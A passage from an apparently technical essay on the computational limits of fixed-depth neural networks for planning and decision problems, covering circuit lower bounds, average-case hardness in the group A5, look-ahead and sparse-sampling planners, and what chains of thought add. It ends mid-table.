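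OpenAI also proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), nobody has proved a matching bound for Boolean circuits.

The same OpenAI paper did contain a new bound for Boolean circuits, but on a different problem, deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a version of the proof checked with the proof assistant Lean. Circuits of two-input gates need size at least proportional to n · (log n)^η, where n is the number of input bits and η is a positive constant that the proof does not specify. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, describes the bound as the first for a problem of this kind to grow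 faster than n.

The result applies to circuits of any depth, but it cannot separate TC0 from a larger class. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compare every pair of items at once, so the problem is already in AC0.

P versus NP also remains open, and experts disagree about how close a proof is. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that P and NP differ at 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% because of the 3-SAT algorithm. A day later, after the matrix multiplication bound, he expected a proof before long (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Fortnow disagreed in Computational Complexity on December 3, arguing that no good approach to the problem exists. A proof that P and NP differ would show that uniform TC0 and NP differ, which would settle the 3-SAT process when one set of weights is used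 for all lengths. It would not settle the cup game, the block problem or the circuit-value process.

### Every real game is finite

The strongest objection to applying these theorems to real agents is that every real game has a finite number of positions, so a lookup table could hold the best move for each. The theorems therefore don't rule out a shallow network that plays perfect chess on a standard 8×8 board.

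This is correct, but the table would be enormous. John Tromp has estimated that chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. With one entry per position, the table would have more than 10³² times as many entries as a trillion-parameter network has parameters. Filling it in at a billion billion entries per second would take about a billion times the age of the universe. Chess programs use complete tables only for endings with up to seven pieces on the board.

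These numbers rule out the table, but a much smaller circuit might play perfectly. Good moves follow patterns, and a circuit that exploited them all would not need a separate gate for each position. Known methods are far from ruling out such a circuit. Before the new bound for distinct items, the best lower bound on the size of general circuits computing an explicitly defined function of n bits was about 3.5n gates. A chess position takes about 260 bits to write down, so that bound gives only about 910 gates.

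Theorists have proved that some other finite problems need impossibly large circuits. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that any circuit that decides the truth of every formula of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, whatever its depth. Their proof relies on the fact that a short formula in this language can describe a function too complex for any smaller circuit. An agent with fewer gates that had to bet on whether such formulas are true could not always bet correctly. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for chess.

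Fortnow's discussion of non-uniform circuits in Computational Complexity suggests that the objection matters in practice. A trained network resembles a non-uniform circuit because a long computation fixes its weights in advance, and developers replace it with a larger retrained network when they can. Fortnow concludes that non-uniform circuits are far more powerful than anyone expected, since theorists had long thought that using a different circuit for each input length rarely helped.

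The proof about Sokoban does not apply to a series of models as a whole if the series is a non-uniform family. The limit for the five-cup game still applies to such a series if non-uniform TC0 does not contain NC1, the number of layers stays bounded, and the networks grow only polynomially with the number of rearrangements. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that even if P and NP differ, neural networks may work well on the problems people care about.

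## How much reward a shallow policy must lose

A theorem that no fixed-depth network can act optimally in every state implies only that each such network errs in at least one state. A policy that errs in one state out of a billion could still be excellent. The reward a policy loses depends on how often it reaches states where it errs and how much each error reduces the reward.

A small change to the cup game makes errors this rare. Suppose the dealer uses only the 60 even permutations (those that take an even number of swaps) and nearly always moves the cups in at most three rounds. A paper by He and colleagues gives a shallow circuit for this case. For each round, the circuit counts the moves up to that point, which identifies the first, second and third moves. A table with 60³ = 216,000 rows then gives their combined effect. If the dealer makes more than three moves in n rounds with probability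 at most 2⁻ⁿ, the circuit for 30 rounds errs at most about once in a billion games. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no shallow circuit is right in every game of every length, but a shallow player loses almost no reward.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues measure this with the ceiling of a task, which is the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it. Inputs x of length n are drawn from a distribution, and each has a correct answer y(x). The ceiling at depth d and size nˢ is the highest probability, over random inputs and the circuit's coin flips, that a circuit within those limits outputs y(x). The constants d and s have to stay fixed as n grows, because a large enough lookup table can answer every input of any single length.

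They then distinguish three degrees of seriality:

| Degree | Accuracy of shallow circuits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| inherently serial | none is right on every input | even permutations, rarely more than three real moves |
| average-case serial | at most 1 − ε on long inputs, for some fixed ε > 0 | random permutations from all 120 |
| maximally serial | no better than guessing on long inputs, apart from a negligible term | random permutations from the 60 even ones |

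In all three examples, the task is to name the final arrangement of the cups. With only the 60 even permutations, which form the group A5, a random guess is right 1/60 of the time. On random lists, no shallow circuit is right more than 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ of the time, for any constant k, once n is large enough. With all 120 permutations, a random guess is right 1/120 of the time, but a shallow circuit can do twice as well. It counts the permutations that take an odd number of swaps to find whether the final arrangement is even or odd, then guesses among the 60 arrangements that remain. Shallow circuits can do essentially no better than this, as He and colleagues prove.

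The first example needs only the usual conjecture that non-uniform TC0 does not contain NC1. Under that conjecture, every shallow circuit family fails at infinitely many lengths but might succeed at infinitely many others. For the other two examples, He and colleagues assume that every such family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. Without this stronger assumption, the bounds of about 1/60 still hold at infinitely many lengths.

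For networks limited to AC0, the two-cup game is a maximally serial task, and this result does not depend on any unproven conjecture. When the dealer swaps at random, an AC0 circuit's accuracy exceeds 1/2 by an amount that shrinks almost exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

### Why random lists are as hard as the worst ones

Computing products in A5 cannot be hard on just a few inputs and easy on the rest, because a circuit can turn any list of permutations into a random one. Given g₁, …, gₙ, it draws random even permutations h₀, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · gᵢ · hᵢ. The new list is uniformly random whatever the original was. Neighbouring random factors cancel, so the new product is h₀⁻¹ · (g₁ ⋯ gₙ) · hₙ. The circuit has h₀ and hₙ, so it can recover the original product.

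Suppose some shallow circuit were right on 60% of random lists. One could turn a difficult list into many random versions, run copies of the circuit on all of them in parallel, and take the most common answer. This would solve the problem for every list in constant depth.

An accuracy just above 1/60 is harder to handle, because a particular wrong answer might be more common than the right one. But the pattern of errors is the same for every original list, so the circuit can store it as a table of 60 frequencies. It compares the observed answers with this table under each of the 60 possible products and picks the best fit. Two products could fit equally well only if the pattern had a certain symmetry. A5 cannot be broken down into smaller groups, and He and colleagues prove that even one such symmetry would force all 60 frequencies to be nearly equal. The circuit would then be right only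 about 1/60 of the time, contradicting its assumed accuracy.

The hardness of random lists comes originally from cryptography. Miles and Viola (2012), in *Shielding circuits with groups*, hide a computation inside products in A5, so that someone who can compute only a limited function of the signals on the wires learns nothing useful. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then at infinitely many lengths a shallow circuit with a short output behaves almost identically on random lists and on lists with any particular product. This is stronger than showing that the circuit cannot name the product, because it means the circuit cannot find even one ball. A shallow cup player therefore wins about one game in five. For circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and only a few majority gates, Miles and Viola prove the protection without any conjecture.

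The result extends to deeper circuits when the permutations act on more objects. *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1* (2013) considers lists of t permutations of t objects. If NC1 and L differ, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot distinguish lists with a given product from lists whose product leaves every object in place.

A similar gap appears when inferring causes from their effects. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) studies a random process that spreads a label from the root of a tree to its leaves, where the task is to infer the root's label from the leaves. In some cases this can be done with very high accuracy, but if a TC0 circuit could do better than guessing, TC0 would equal NC1.

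No one knows how to disguise most planning problems this way. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that if any instance of an NP-complete problem could be disguised as random instances of the same problem, all chosen in parallel, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The theorems about the 3-SAT process and Sokoban therefore give no error rate for typical formulas or levels.

### Trained networks on products in A5

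He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers and vectors of width 512 on random lists of even permutations. Some of the networks learned to write a chain of thought, which is text that a model generates and reads back before it answers. Here the chain was the running product after each permutation. These networks computed the final product with accuracy 1.000 at every length tested, up to 128.

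He and colleagues then replaced the finished chain with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy fell to 0.0148–0.0188, compared with 0.0167 for guessing. For networks also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final answer, accuracy fell from 0.709–0.804 to 0.014–0.019.

The fall matches the theorem, but it is not evidence that the task is serial, because the same fall occurred on two control groups of 60 elements for which shallow circuits can compute every product. One was addition modulo 60, and the other combined even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. The networks had learned to read the answer from the chain, so they failed without it even where a shallow method exists.

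Networks trained to answer without a chain provide a better test of depth. Their training target at every position was the correct running product. He et al. recorded the tracked prefix, which is the furthest position up to which accuracy never fell below 90%.

| Layers | Tracked prefix | Accuracy on the final product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 permutations | collapses at length 16 |
| 4 | about 30 | collapses at length 64 |
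| 8 | about 110 | still 0.886 at length 64 |

For a given depth, the length of the tracked prefix levelled off as the lists grew longer. Training also affects where it levels off. Merrill and Sabharwal's rule for their own networks of the same width gives only about 31 permutations at eight layers, though they required 95% accuracy.

The networks often scored below a task's ceiling. Without a chain, they mastered addition modulo 60 at length 128. On the other control group, they computed the part of the answer that depends only on counts and guessed among the four remaining candidates, so their accuracy was 1/4, although the ceiling is 1. When the final answer was the only training target, networks without a chain learned nothing on any group, even for sums of eight numbers modulo 60.

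Shorter chains also failed, for reasons the theorem does not explain. He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write only every second running product, or fewer, and accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. With every second product, each step combines only the previous result and two new permutations. Four layers are enough to combine about 30 permutations, so the obstacle was probably training.

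### Open-weight models on the same task

He and colleagues also gave the problem in words to four Qwen3 general-purpose language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object that starts in one of 60 named orientations, such as "Upright-North", and goes through a list of rotations. For each rotation, the prompt listed the result from each of the 60 orientations. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens before naming the final orientation. The table gives the largest model's accuracy on 200 problems per entry, first with its own chain and then with filler in place of the chain.

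| Task | 4 items | 8 items |
|---|---|---|
| even permutations of five objects | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 |
| addition modulo 60 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 |
| permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 |
| counting marked items in a text | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.38 |

He and colleagues had expected the models to lose almost nothing on the last three tasks, whose ceilings are 1. Instead, the models lost about as much on addition modulo 60 as on the even permutations. The theorem gives only an upper bound on accuracy without a chain, so it is consistent with these results but does not explain them.

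A lack of depth cannot explain them either. Two layers were enough for the small networks to follow about eight permutations, yet the largest Qwen3 model could not follow four without its chain. One likely reason is that the small networks had memorized a single multiplication table over thousands of training steps, while Qwen3 had to look up each rotation in a table it had never seen. The orientation names also make it harder to see that one of the tasks is just addition. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributes, or why accuracy with a chain falls to 0.04 or less at 16 rotations.

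### Two versions of one decision

In a decision problem, how much reward a shallow policy loses depends on when the agent has to commit to a choice. Suppose an agent sees a list of n random even permutations, names the final arrangement and earns 1 for a correct answer. The optimal policy always earns 1. Under the assumption that He and colleagues make, a shallow policy earns about 1/60 on average when the list is long.

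Now suppose the agent names the arrangement after every permutation, and the environment then displays the correct one. At each step the agent needs only the displayed arrangement and the next permutation. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations, so a table with one entry for each is an optimal policy for lists of any length. As in the circuit-value process, the environment stores the intermediate results.

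If the environment displays the arrangement only every m rounds, a shallow policy can still be optimal for any fixed m. The experiments suggest that a trained four-layer network would do well with m up to about 30. If m grows in proportion to the square root of n and the list is long, the agent can again only guess at each checkpoint.

The loss also depends on the number of possible answers. With two equally likely answers, guessing already earns half the optimum. If the agent must name the products of three separate lists and earns 1 only when all three are right, a shallow policy earns about 1/216,000, because no list helps it find the product of another. A safe option reduces the loss. If the agent can decline to answer and receive 0.9, a policy that always declines loses only a tenth of the optimum.

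### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Discounting makes distant rewards count for less, so an agent can ignore rewards beyond a certain point and lose little reward overall. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent starts with an estimated value of 0 for every state and updates the estimates by applying the Bellman equation k times. It then takes the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state.

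The estimates leave out only rewards more than k steps away, which are worth at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). The next state is one step in the future, so the estimate for each action is wrong by at most γᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ). At worst, the best action looks too bad by this amount and another looks too good by the same amount. The chosen action is therefore worse than the best one by at most

β = 2γᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − γ).

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an agent whose actions are each at most β worse than the best loses at most β + γβ + γ²β + … = β/(1 − γ) in total. The total loss from looking k rounds ahead is therefore at most

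2γᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)².

| γ | Highest possible total | Rounds for a loss of at most 0.1 | Action sequences with two actions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 72 | 2⁷³, about 10²² |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,214 | 2¹²¹⁵, about 10³⁶⁶ |

The number of rounds depends on γ and the permitted loss but not on the number of states. If the states are listed explicitly, a shallow circuit can carry out a round for all of them at once, because a round uses only multiplication, addition and comparison. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a round takes about 10 million multiplications. A fixed number of rounds keeps the depth constant, so a shallow circuit can come within 0.1 of the optimal reward in every such process, although computing the optimal values exactly is P-complete.

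If the process has a succinct description, it may have too many states to update them all, but a circuit can instead explore the possible futures from the current state. When shallow circuits can compute the rules and each action has only a few possible outcomes, the resulting policy is formally shallow, because 2¹²¹⁵ is a constant. But the circuit is far too large to build, so the policy's membership in TC0 shows very little about what a network of realistic size can do.

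### Sampling the future

Chance makes the tree of possible futures even larger, because an action may lead to any of an enormous number of states. Kearns and colleagues found that a planner can ignore nearly all of these states. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a random next state. It tries each action C times from the current state, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth H. It gives the last states a value of 0 and works backwards, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state.

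The required number of samples does not depend on the number of states, because the planner has to estimate only the average value of the next state, not the probability of each possible one. Similarly, an opinion poll in a large country needs no more respondents than one in a small country. Sampling errors also stay bounded as they accumulate. If sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level, the error at the next level up is at most γ times the sum of λ and the error below. After H levels, the total is at most λ/(1 − γ) + γᴴ · Vmax, where Vmax is the highest possible total reward.

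The work is proportional to (number of actions × C)ᴴ. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give H = 101 and C of about 9 trillion. The tree then has roughly 10¹³³⁷ nodes, compared with 10²² action sequences without chance. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root. Merging copies of the same state helps much more if the agent can reach only a few states. If the number of actions, γ and the permitted loss are fixed, the tree has constant size, so sampling gives a shallow policy whenever a shallow circuit can run the simulator.

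Kearns and colleagues also prove that a planner with only a simulator must make a number of calls that grows exponentially with the horizon. In their example, the agent moves down a binary tree, and one randomly chosen leaf holds the only reward. The planner learns nothing about the reward's location until it tries that leaf. When γ is 0.9 and the permitted loss is 0.1, the reward lies about 22 steps away and the planner needs about 4 million simulator calls. At γ = 0.99, it needs about 10⁶⁹. These calls can run in parallel, so the bound is on total work, not depth.

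*Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) reduces computation by sharing samples. Its planner uses one layer of sampled successors for all the paths that reach that layer, instead of growing a separate subtree below every sampled state. This should help most when many paths lead to similar states. In the tree with a single hidden reward, every path leads to a different leaf, so sharing would not reduce computation.

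### Why approximation can still be hard

The look-ahead result applies only when shallow circuits can compute or simulate the rules, γ stays fixed, rewards stay bounded and the permitted loss does not shrink as the problem grows. It is consistent with proofs that even approximately optimal policies can be too hard for shallow circuits to compute, because each hard case in those proofs violates at least one of these conditions.

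| Decision problem | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| name the product of n permutations at once | no shallow circuit can compute the reward |
| decide whether to give up in the 3-SAT process | there is no discount |
| persuade Allender and colleagues' verifier | the reward grows with the length of the conversation |
| choose between a game with k coin flips and a guaranteed payoff | the permitted loss shrinks as k grows |

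The task of naming the product takes a single step, so discounting doesn't affect it. An agent that knew the reward for each answer would only need to look one step ahead, but computing those rewards requires multiplying the whole list.

In the 3-SAT process, the difficulty comes from the delay before the reward. With 300 variables and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 would be worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at the start, so continuing and giving up would have almost the same value.

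Allender and colleagues' result concerns the fraction of the optimal reward that a policy earns. If the final reward were capped at 1, every policy would be within 0.1 of the optimum in a long conversation, but the best polynomial-size policy would still earn only a tiny fraction of the optimal reward.

For larger problems it often makes sense to move γ closer to 1, because their useful plans take longer. If γ is 1 − 1/n, the number of rounds that guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 grows slightly faster than n, reaching about 16,800 when n is 1,000. A policy with that many rounds no longer has fixed depth. In chess, a win after 80 moves is worth as much as a win after 20, so γ is 1 and the bound gives no finite number of rounds.

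## What chain of thought adds

A model that writes a chain of thought runs all its layers once for every token. Each new token joins the input for the next pass, so the first layer can use a result that took the whole depth of the network to compute. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out about 32,000 layers of computation in sequence.

In the cup game, suppose the ball starts in place 1 and the dealer makes four rearrangements: 42315, 12534, 42315 and 12534. The model writes down the ball's place after each one.

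| Pass | Last recorded place | Next rearrangement | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42315 (swap places 1 and 4) | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 12534 (places 5, 3, 4 go to 3, 4, 5) | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 42315 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 12534 | 3 |

On each pass, attention fetches the ball's last recorded place and the next rearrangement, and the feedforward step looks up the new place in a table with 5 × 120 = 600 rows. This way, a network of fixed depth can follow the ball through any number of rearrangements.

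The tokens help because they carry intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* uses this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered immediately. The accuracy of trained networks likewise fell to chance when He and colleagues erased the networks' chains of thought.

A chain also gives a network more to learn from, because every intermediate result is a training target. To separate this benefit from that of the extra computation, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* trained some networks to output the running products of permutations without reading them back. Only the networks that could read their own chain learned the task well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. A single layer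 with a chain was enough for another serial task, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime.

### From short chains to long ones

A transformer that generates a constant number k of chain-of-thought tokens stays in TC0. The circuit for k passes is a stack of k one-pass circuits, and k times a constant depth is constant.

If the chain's length grows with log n, the stack grows too. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* describes a different circuit, which checks every possible chain in parallel. If the model writes 20 bits, there are 2²⁰ possible chains. For each chain, the circuit tests whether every bit is the one the model would write given the bits before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. When n is 1,024, 20 bits is 2 log₂ n, and the number of chains is n². The same relation holds as n grows, so the circuit has polynomial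 size. A larger vocabulary raises the exponent, but the exponent still doesn't depend on n. Transformers with logarithmic chains therefore stay in TC0.

This method fails when the chain is as long as the input, because the number of possible chains is then exponential in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that n + 1 tokens are enough to recognize any regular language, where n is the input length. A regular language is a yes/no question that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer by reading the input once. Whether the ball ends under the first cup is such a question, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, linear chains can solve problems that no single pass can.

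Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t tokens. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes one cell at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. No token stores the whole tape, so the transformer has to compute which symbol is now under the head. It adds up the moves to find the head's position, then looks up the symbol the machine wrote when the head was last there. For example, if the head starts at cell 5 and moves left, left and right, it is now at cell 4, which still holds the symbol written at step 2.

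Attention computes averages, not sums. At the i-th token it gives the tape head's position h divided by i, so the same cell produces different fractions at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem with layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector. Applying it to a vector built from h/i and 1/i gives a result that depends only on h, so the model can detect when two positions match.

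In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer. Each pass compares the newest position with at most n + t others, so the run takes time roughly proportional to (n + t)². A transformer with a polynomially long chain can therefore solve only problems in P, and it can solve all of them because it can simulate a Turing machine. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. The transformer's simulation of a Turing machine assumes attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions, about log n bits per number, and a slightly generalized form of normalization.

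*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* gives another proof, which simulates circuits instead of Turing machines. Each token is the value of one gate, and the position encoding specifies which earlier values to combine. T tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, whatever its depth, even if the model computes with constant precision. But the position encodings contain the circuit, so each input length may need its own weights. With separate weights for each length, chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P/poly.

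*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) brings the Turing machine simulation closer to real models by using softmax attention and low-precision numbers. The networks' depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. In return, a common 16-bit format is precise enough for up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

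Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any reasonable length r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, chains of thought of length r(n)^(1+ε) can solve problems that chains of length r(n) cannot. For example, chains of length n^1.01 can solve problems that linear ones cannot. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965), which states that Turing machines with substantially more time can solve more problems. Translating chains into Turing machines and back loses efficiency, so the theorem directly separates only chains of length r from chains of length r⁹. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose that lengths r and r^1.01 are equally powerful. By padding the inputs, they show that r and r^1.02 must then be equally powerful, and so must r and r^1.04. After ten doublings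 the exponent exceeds 9, which contradicts the first separation. The argument does not identify a natural planning problem that needs the longer chain, and it does not apply to chains shorter than the input, for which the question is open.

### Which planning problems a chain covers

| Chain length | What the model can solve | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| none, constant or logarithmic | problems in TC0 | whether to repair a worn machine |
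| proportional to n | every regular language | which cup to point to |
| proportional to n² | whether a path exists in a listed graph | whether to set out for B from A |
| polynomial | every problem in P | the best action in a listed decision process with chance |

Some of the hard choices described earlier need only short and simple chains. To clear a block in the fewest moves, the model can name the block above it, then the next one up, until it reaches the top of the tower. In the circuit-value process with an option to quit, the model can write the value of each node in order, then quit if the output is 0. The environment recorded these values in the original process, and a chain lets the model record them itself before it has to decide whether to quit.

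*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* proves a more general result about dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table whose entries depend on earlier entries. A transformer of constant size can write out the entries in order if each depends on a fixed number of others. The machine owner's table of values has this form, with two thousand entries for a horizon of a thousand days. A model that writes them all can report how much the machine will earn as well as what to do.

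The chain lengths in these theorems are often impractical. For a graph given as a list of a million links, the n² bound gives a chain of about 10¹² tokens, although Merrill and Sabharwal think shorter chains may be enough.

### Decisions that need more than a polynomial chain

A fixed-depth network with a polynomially long chain of thought can solve only problems in P. If P ≠ NP, it therefore cannot always compute the optimal first choice in the 3-SAT process or find shortest plans in Blocksworld. In Sokoban with a button to declare a level unsolvable, it could always choose optimally only if P = PSPACE.

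For chess on an n-by-n board, the limit holds without any unproven assumption. Suppose the player can decline a position, with the same payoffs as for the Sokoban button. The right choice then depends on whether the player can force a win, and deciding this is EXPTIME-complete. If a chain of thought of polynomial length always led to the right choice, every problem in EXPTIME would be in P, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. The theorem's proof uses the same kind of diagonalization as the proof for memory, except that the machine D stops each program after a time limit.

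The argument also implies that, for some constant c > 0, the chain must have at least about 2^(nᶜ) tokens on infinitely many board sizes. Both results assume that the network uses the same weights for every board size, because nobody has proved that P/poly does not contain EXPTIME.

In Allender and colleagues' decision processes, the limit on polynomial-size circuits also covers polynomially long chains, even with separate weights for each size.

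### When memory is the limit

An ordinary chain of thought keeps every token it has written, so a long computation eventually fills the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. But many long computations need little memory. For example, the cup player can discard every recorded place except the last one.

In a summarized chain, the model writes a segment of reasoning and ends it with a summary. It then deletes everything else and continues from the summary. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine this way with segments whose length is proportional to the memory the machine uses. The total number of tokens is still proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

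If the model summarized its whole memory after every step, it would use nearly all its tokens for copying. If it waited too long, the segment would grow larger than the memory it needs. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore make each stretch of work about as long as the summary it starts from, so copying multiplies the total number of tokens by only a constant.

With segments of polynomial length, a model can solve any problem in PSPACE, including whether a Sokoban level is solvable, although the chain might have exponentially many tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein's networks become deeper as the memory grows, but they cite a 2025 construction that keeps the depth constant by using more precise numbers. Perfect chess on large boards would need more than polynomial memory unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

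Summaries also limit what the model can do. A k-bit summary has only 2ᵏ possible values, and a model that always picks its most likely token will loop once a summary recurs.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested summarized chains on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a program that fills in cells and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Six-layer networks learned to do this with summaries after every 512 tokens of work. Without summaries, networks of the same size did badly on long solutions, even when their training included chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

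A larger network, with 12 layers, trained with summaries on Sudoku puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens without them. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest in the test set, which each took between 1 and 9 million tokens. The network could generalize this far because a harder Sudoku takes more steps but no more memory, so each segment looks much like the ones in training. It had learned to carry out a search that someone else designed, which is easier than finding a search method for a new problem.

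### One long chain or many short ones

A model can write many short chains in parallel, rather than one long one, and take the most common answer. This is faster with enough processors, but it adds no sequential steps.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones on a route-finding task. The model receives the links of a graph in random order, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination is connected to the starting point. If TC0 does not contain L, one polynomially long chain can always find the answer, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length can do essentially no better than guessing. A constant-depth threshold circuit can run all the short chains in parallel and count the votes, so the vote is no more powerful than a single pass.

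For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point in a graph. If the graph consists of two separate paths with 100 links each, a searcher can find the answer in 99 steps by following the path from the starting point. After 49 steps or fewer, its chance of being right is exactly one half, and voting over any number of these short chains does not improve it.

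A short chain can also fail when it has more than enough steps to reach the destination by the shortest route. In another family of graphs, the route passes through a series of junctions, and at each one the searcher must choose between a short and a long path to the next without knowing which is shorter. A searcher with too few steps to allow for wrong choices succeeds only if it guesses correctly at most junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that the number of short chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. The proof relies on the simplified model, which they justify by experiment, not by a theorem about transformers.

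Four-layer transformers were trained on graphs of this kind that also had dead ends. Some learned from complete search records, including the wrong turns, while others learned only from shortest paths. On graphs with five stages, the networks trained on search records found a valid route every time, and those trained only on shortest paths never did. The latter seemed to choose at random at each junction, which would lead to the shortest path about once in 768 attempts. At that rate, an even chance of finding it would require about 530 independent chains.

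Three open-weight language models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and voting helped only after that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that extra chains can be a better use of computation than longer ones once each chain is long enough. The best balance between the number and length of chains also depends on the task. A model searching for values that make a formula true can test many guesses independently, but a model following a path needs the result of each step before it can take the next.

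### Learning to write a useful chain

Training may not find weights that produce a useful chain, even if they exist. This matters especially when the only training signal is whether the final answer is right, because the model then has to discover the intermediate steps itself.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* analyses this kind of training on a task much like finding the top block of a tower. The model receives the links of two chains of n points and a starting point in one of them. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the chain it started in. A single layer can learn to follow the links, but because the reward doesn't favour the direct route, it can also earn nearly the full reward by wandering back and forth for a long time before reaching the right end.

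The paper proves that training nevertheless leads to the direct route if a fixed share of the training examples start near the end of a chain. This takes training time polynomial in n, and the model also succeeds from starting points much further from the end. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training.

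This is because an untrained model sometimes jumps to the other chain. Suppose it does so with probability 0.1 at each step. If it starts 3 steps from the end, it has up to a 73% chance of arriving without a jump, so a slightly stronger tendency to move forward noticeably raises its reward. If it starts 50 steps away, that chance is at most 0.5%. Once the model has jumped, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward contains almost no information about whether its steps were good.

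The theorem covers a simple network, with one layer and no softmax, that already has a slight bias toward moving forward, so the paper also reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. The model was trained on systems of equations of varying complexity and rewarded for correct answers in the required format. The table gives its accuracy on the hardest problems.

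| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| only complexity 15 | 52.9% |
| an even mix from 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| an even mix from 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

A model trained without the hardest problems did far better on them than a model trained only on them. Training only on very simple examples also failed. The contrast is less extreme than in the theorem, because a pretrained model can already solve some hard problems. On a version of the task with a single chain of equations, the trained model also developed an efficient method. In 98 of 100 correct solutions, it traced the equations back from the unknown and then calculated forwards.

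Mirtaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also lengthen chains. They took a network that had learned to write only direct paths and repeatedly retrained it on its own answers that contained a valid route. Some of these answers included backtracking, which was absent from the original training data. After four rounds on graphs with three stages, the share of answers with a valid route rose from 21% to 92%, and the chains grew longer. The network could not compute far enough ahead to choose the right path at once, but it could learn a longer search made of easier steps.

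### Value models that reason first

Reinforcement learning for language models sometimes uses a value model, which estimates how likely a partly written solution is to end in a correct answer. If the estimate falls sharply after a step, that step was probably a mistake. Value models usually produce the estimate in a single pass. But the rest of the solution may depend on thousands of further passes by the language model, so an accurate estimate can require a lot of sequential computation.

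Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, took Feng and Zhong's result on P-complete values as a reason to let the value model write a chain of thought before scoring. Their model assesses the partial solution in text, then scores it from 0 to 10. They compared this model with one-pass value models on solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base, measuring the mean squared error of the estimated probability of success.

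| Test problems | One pass | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
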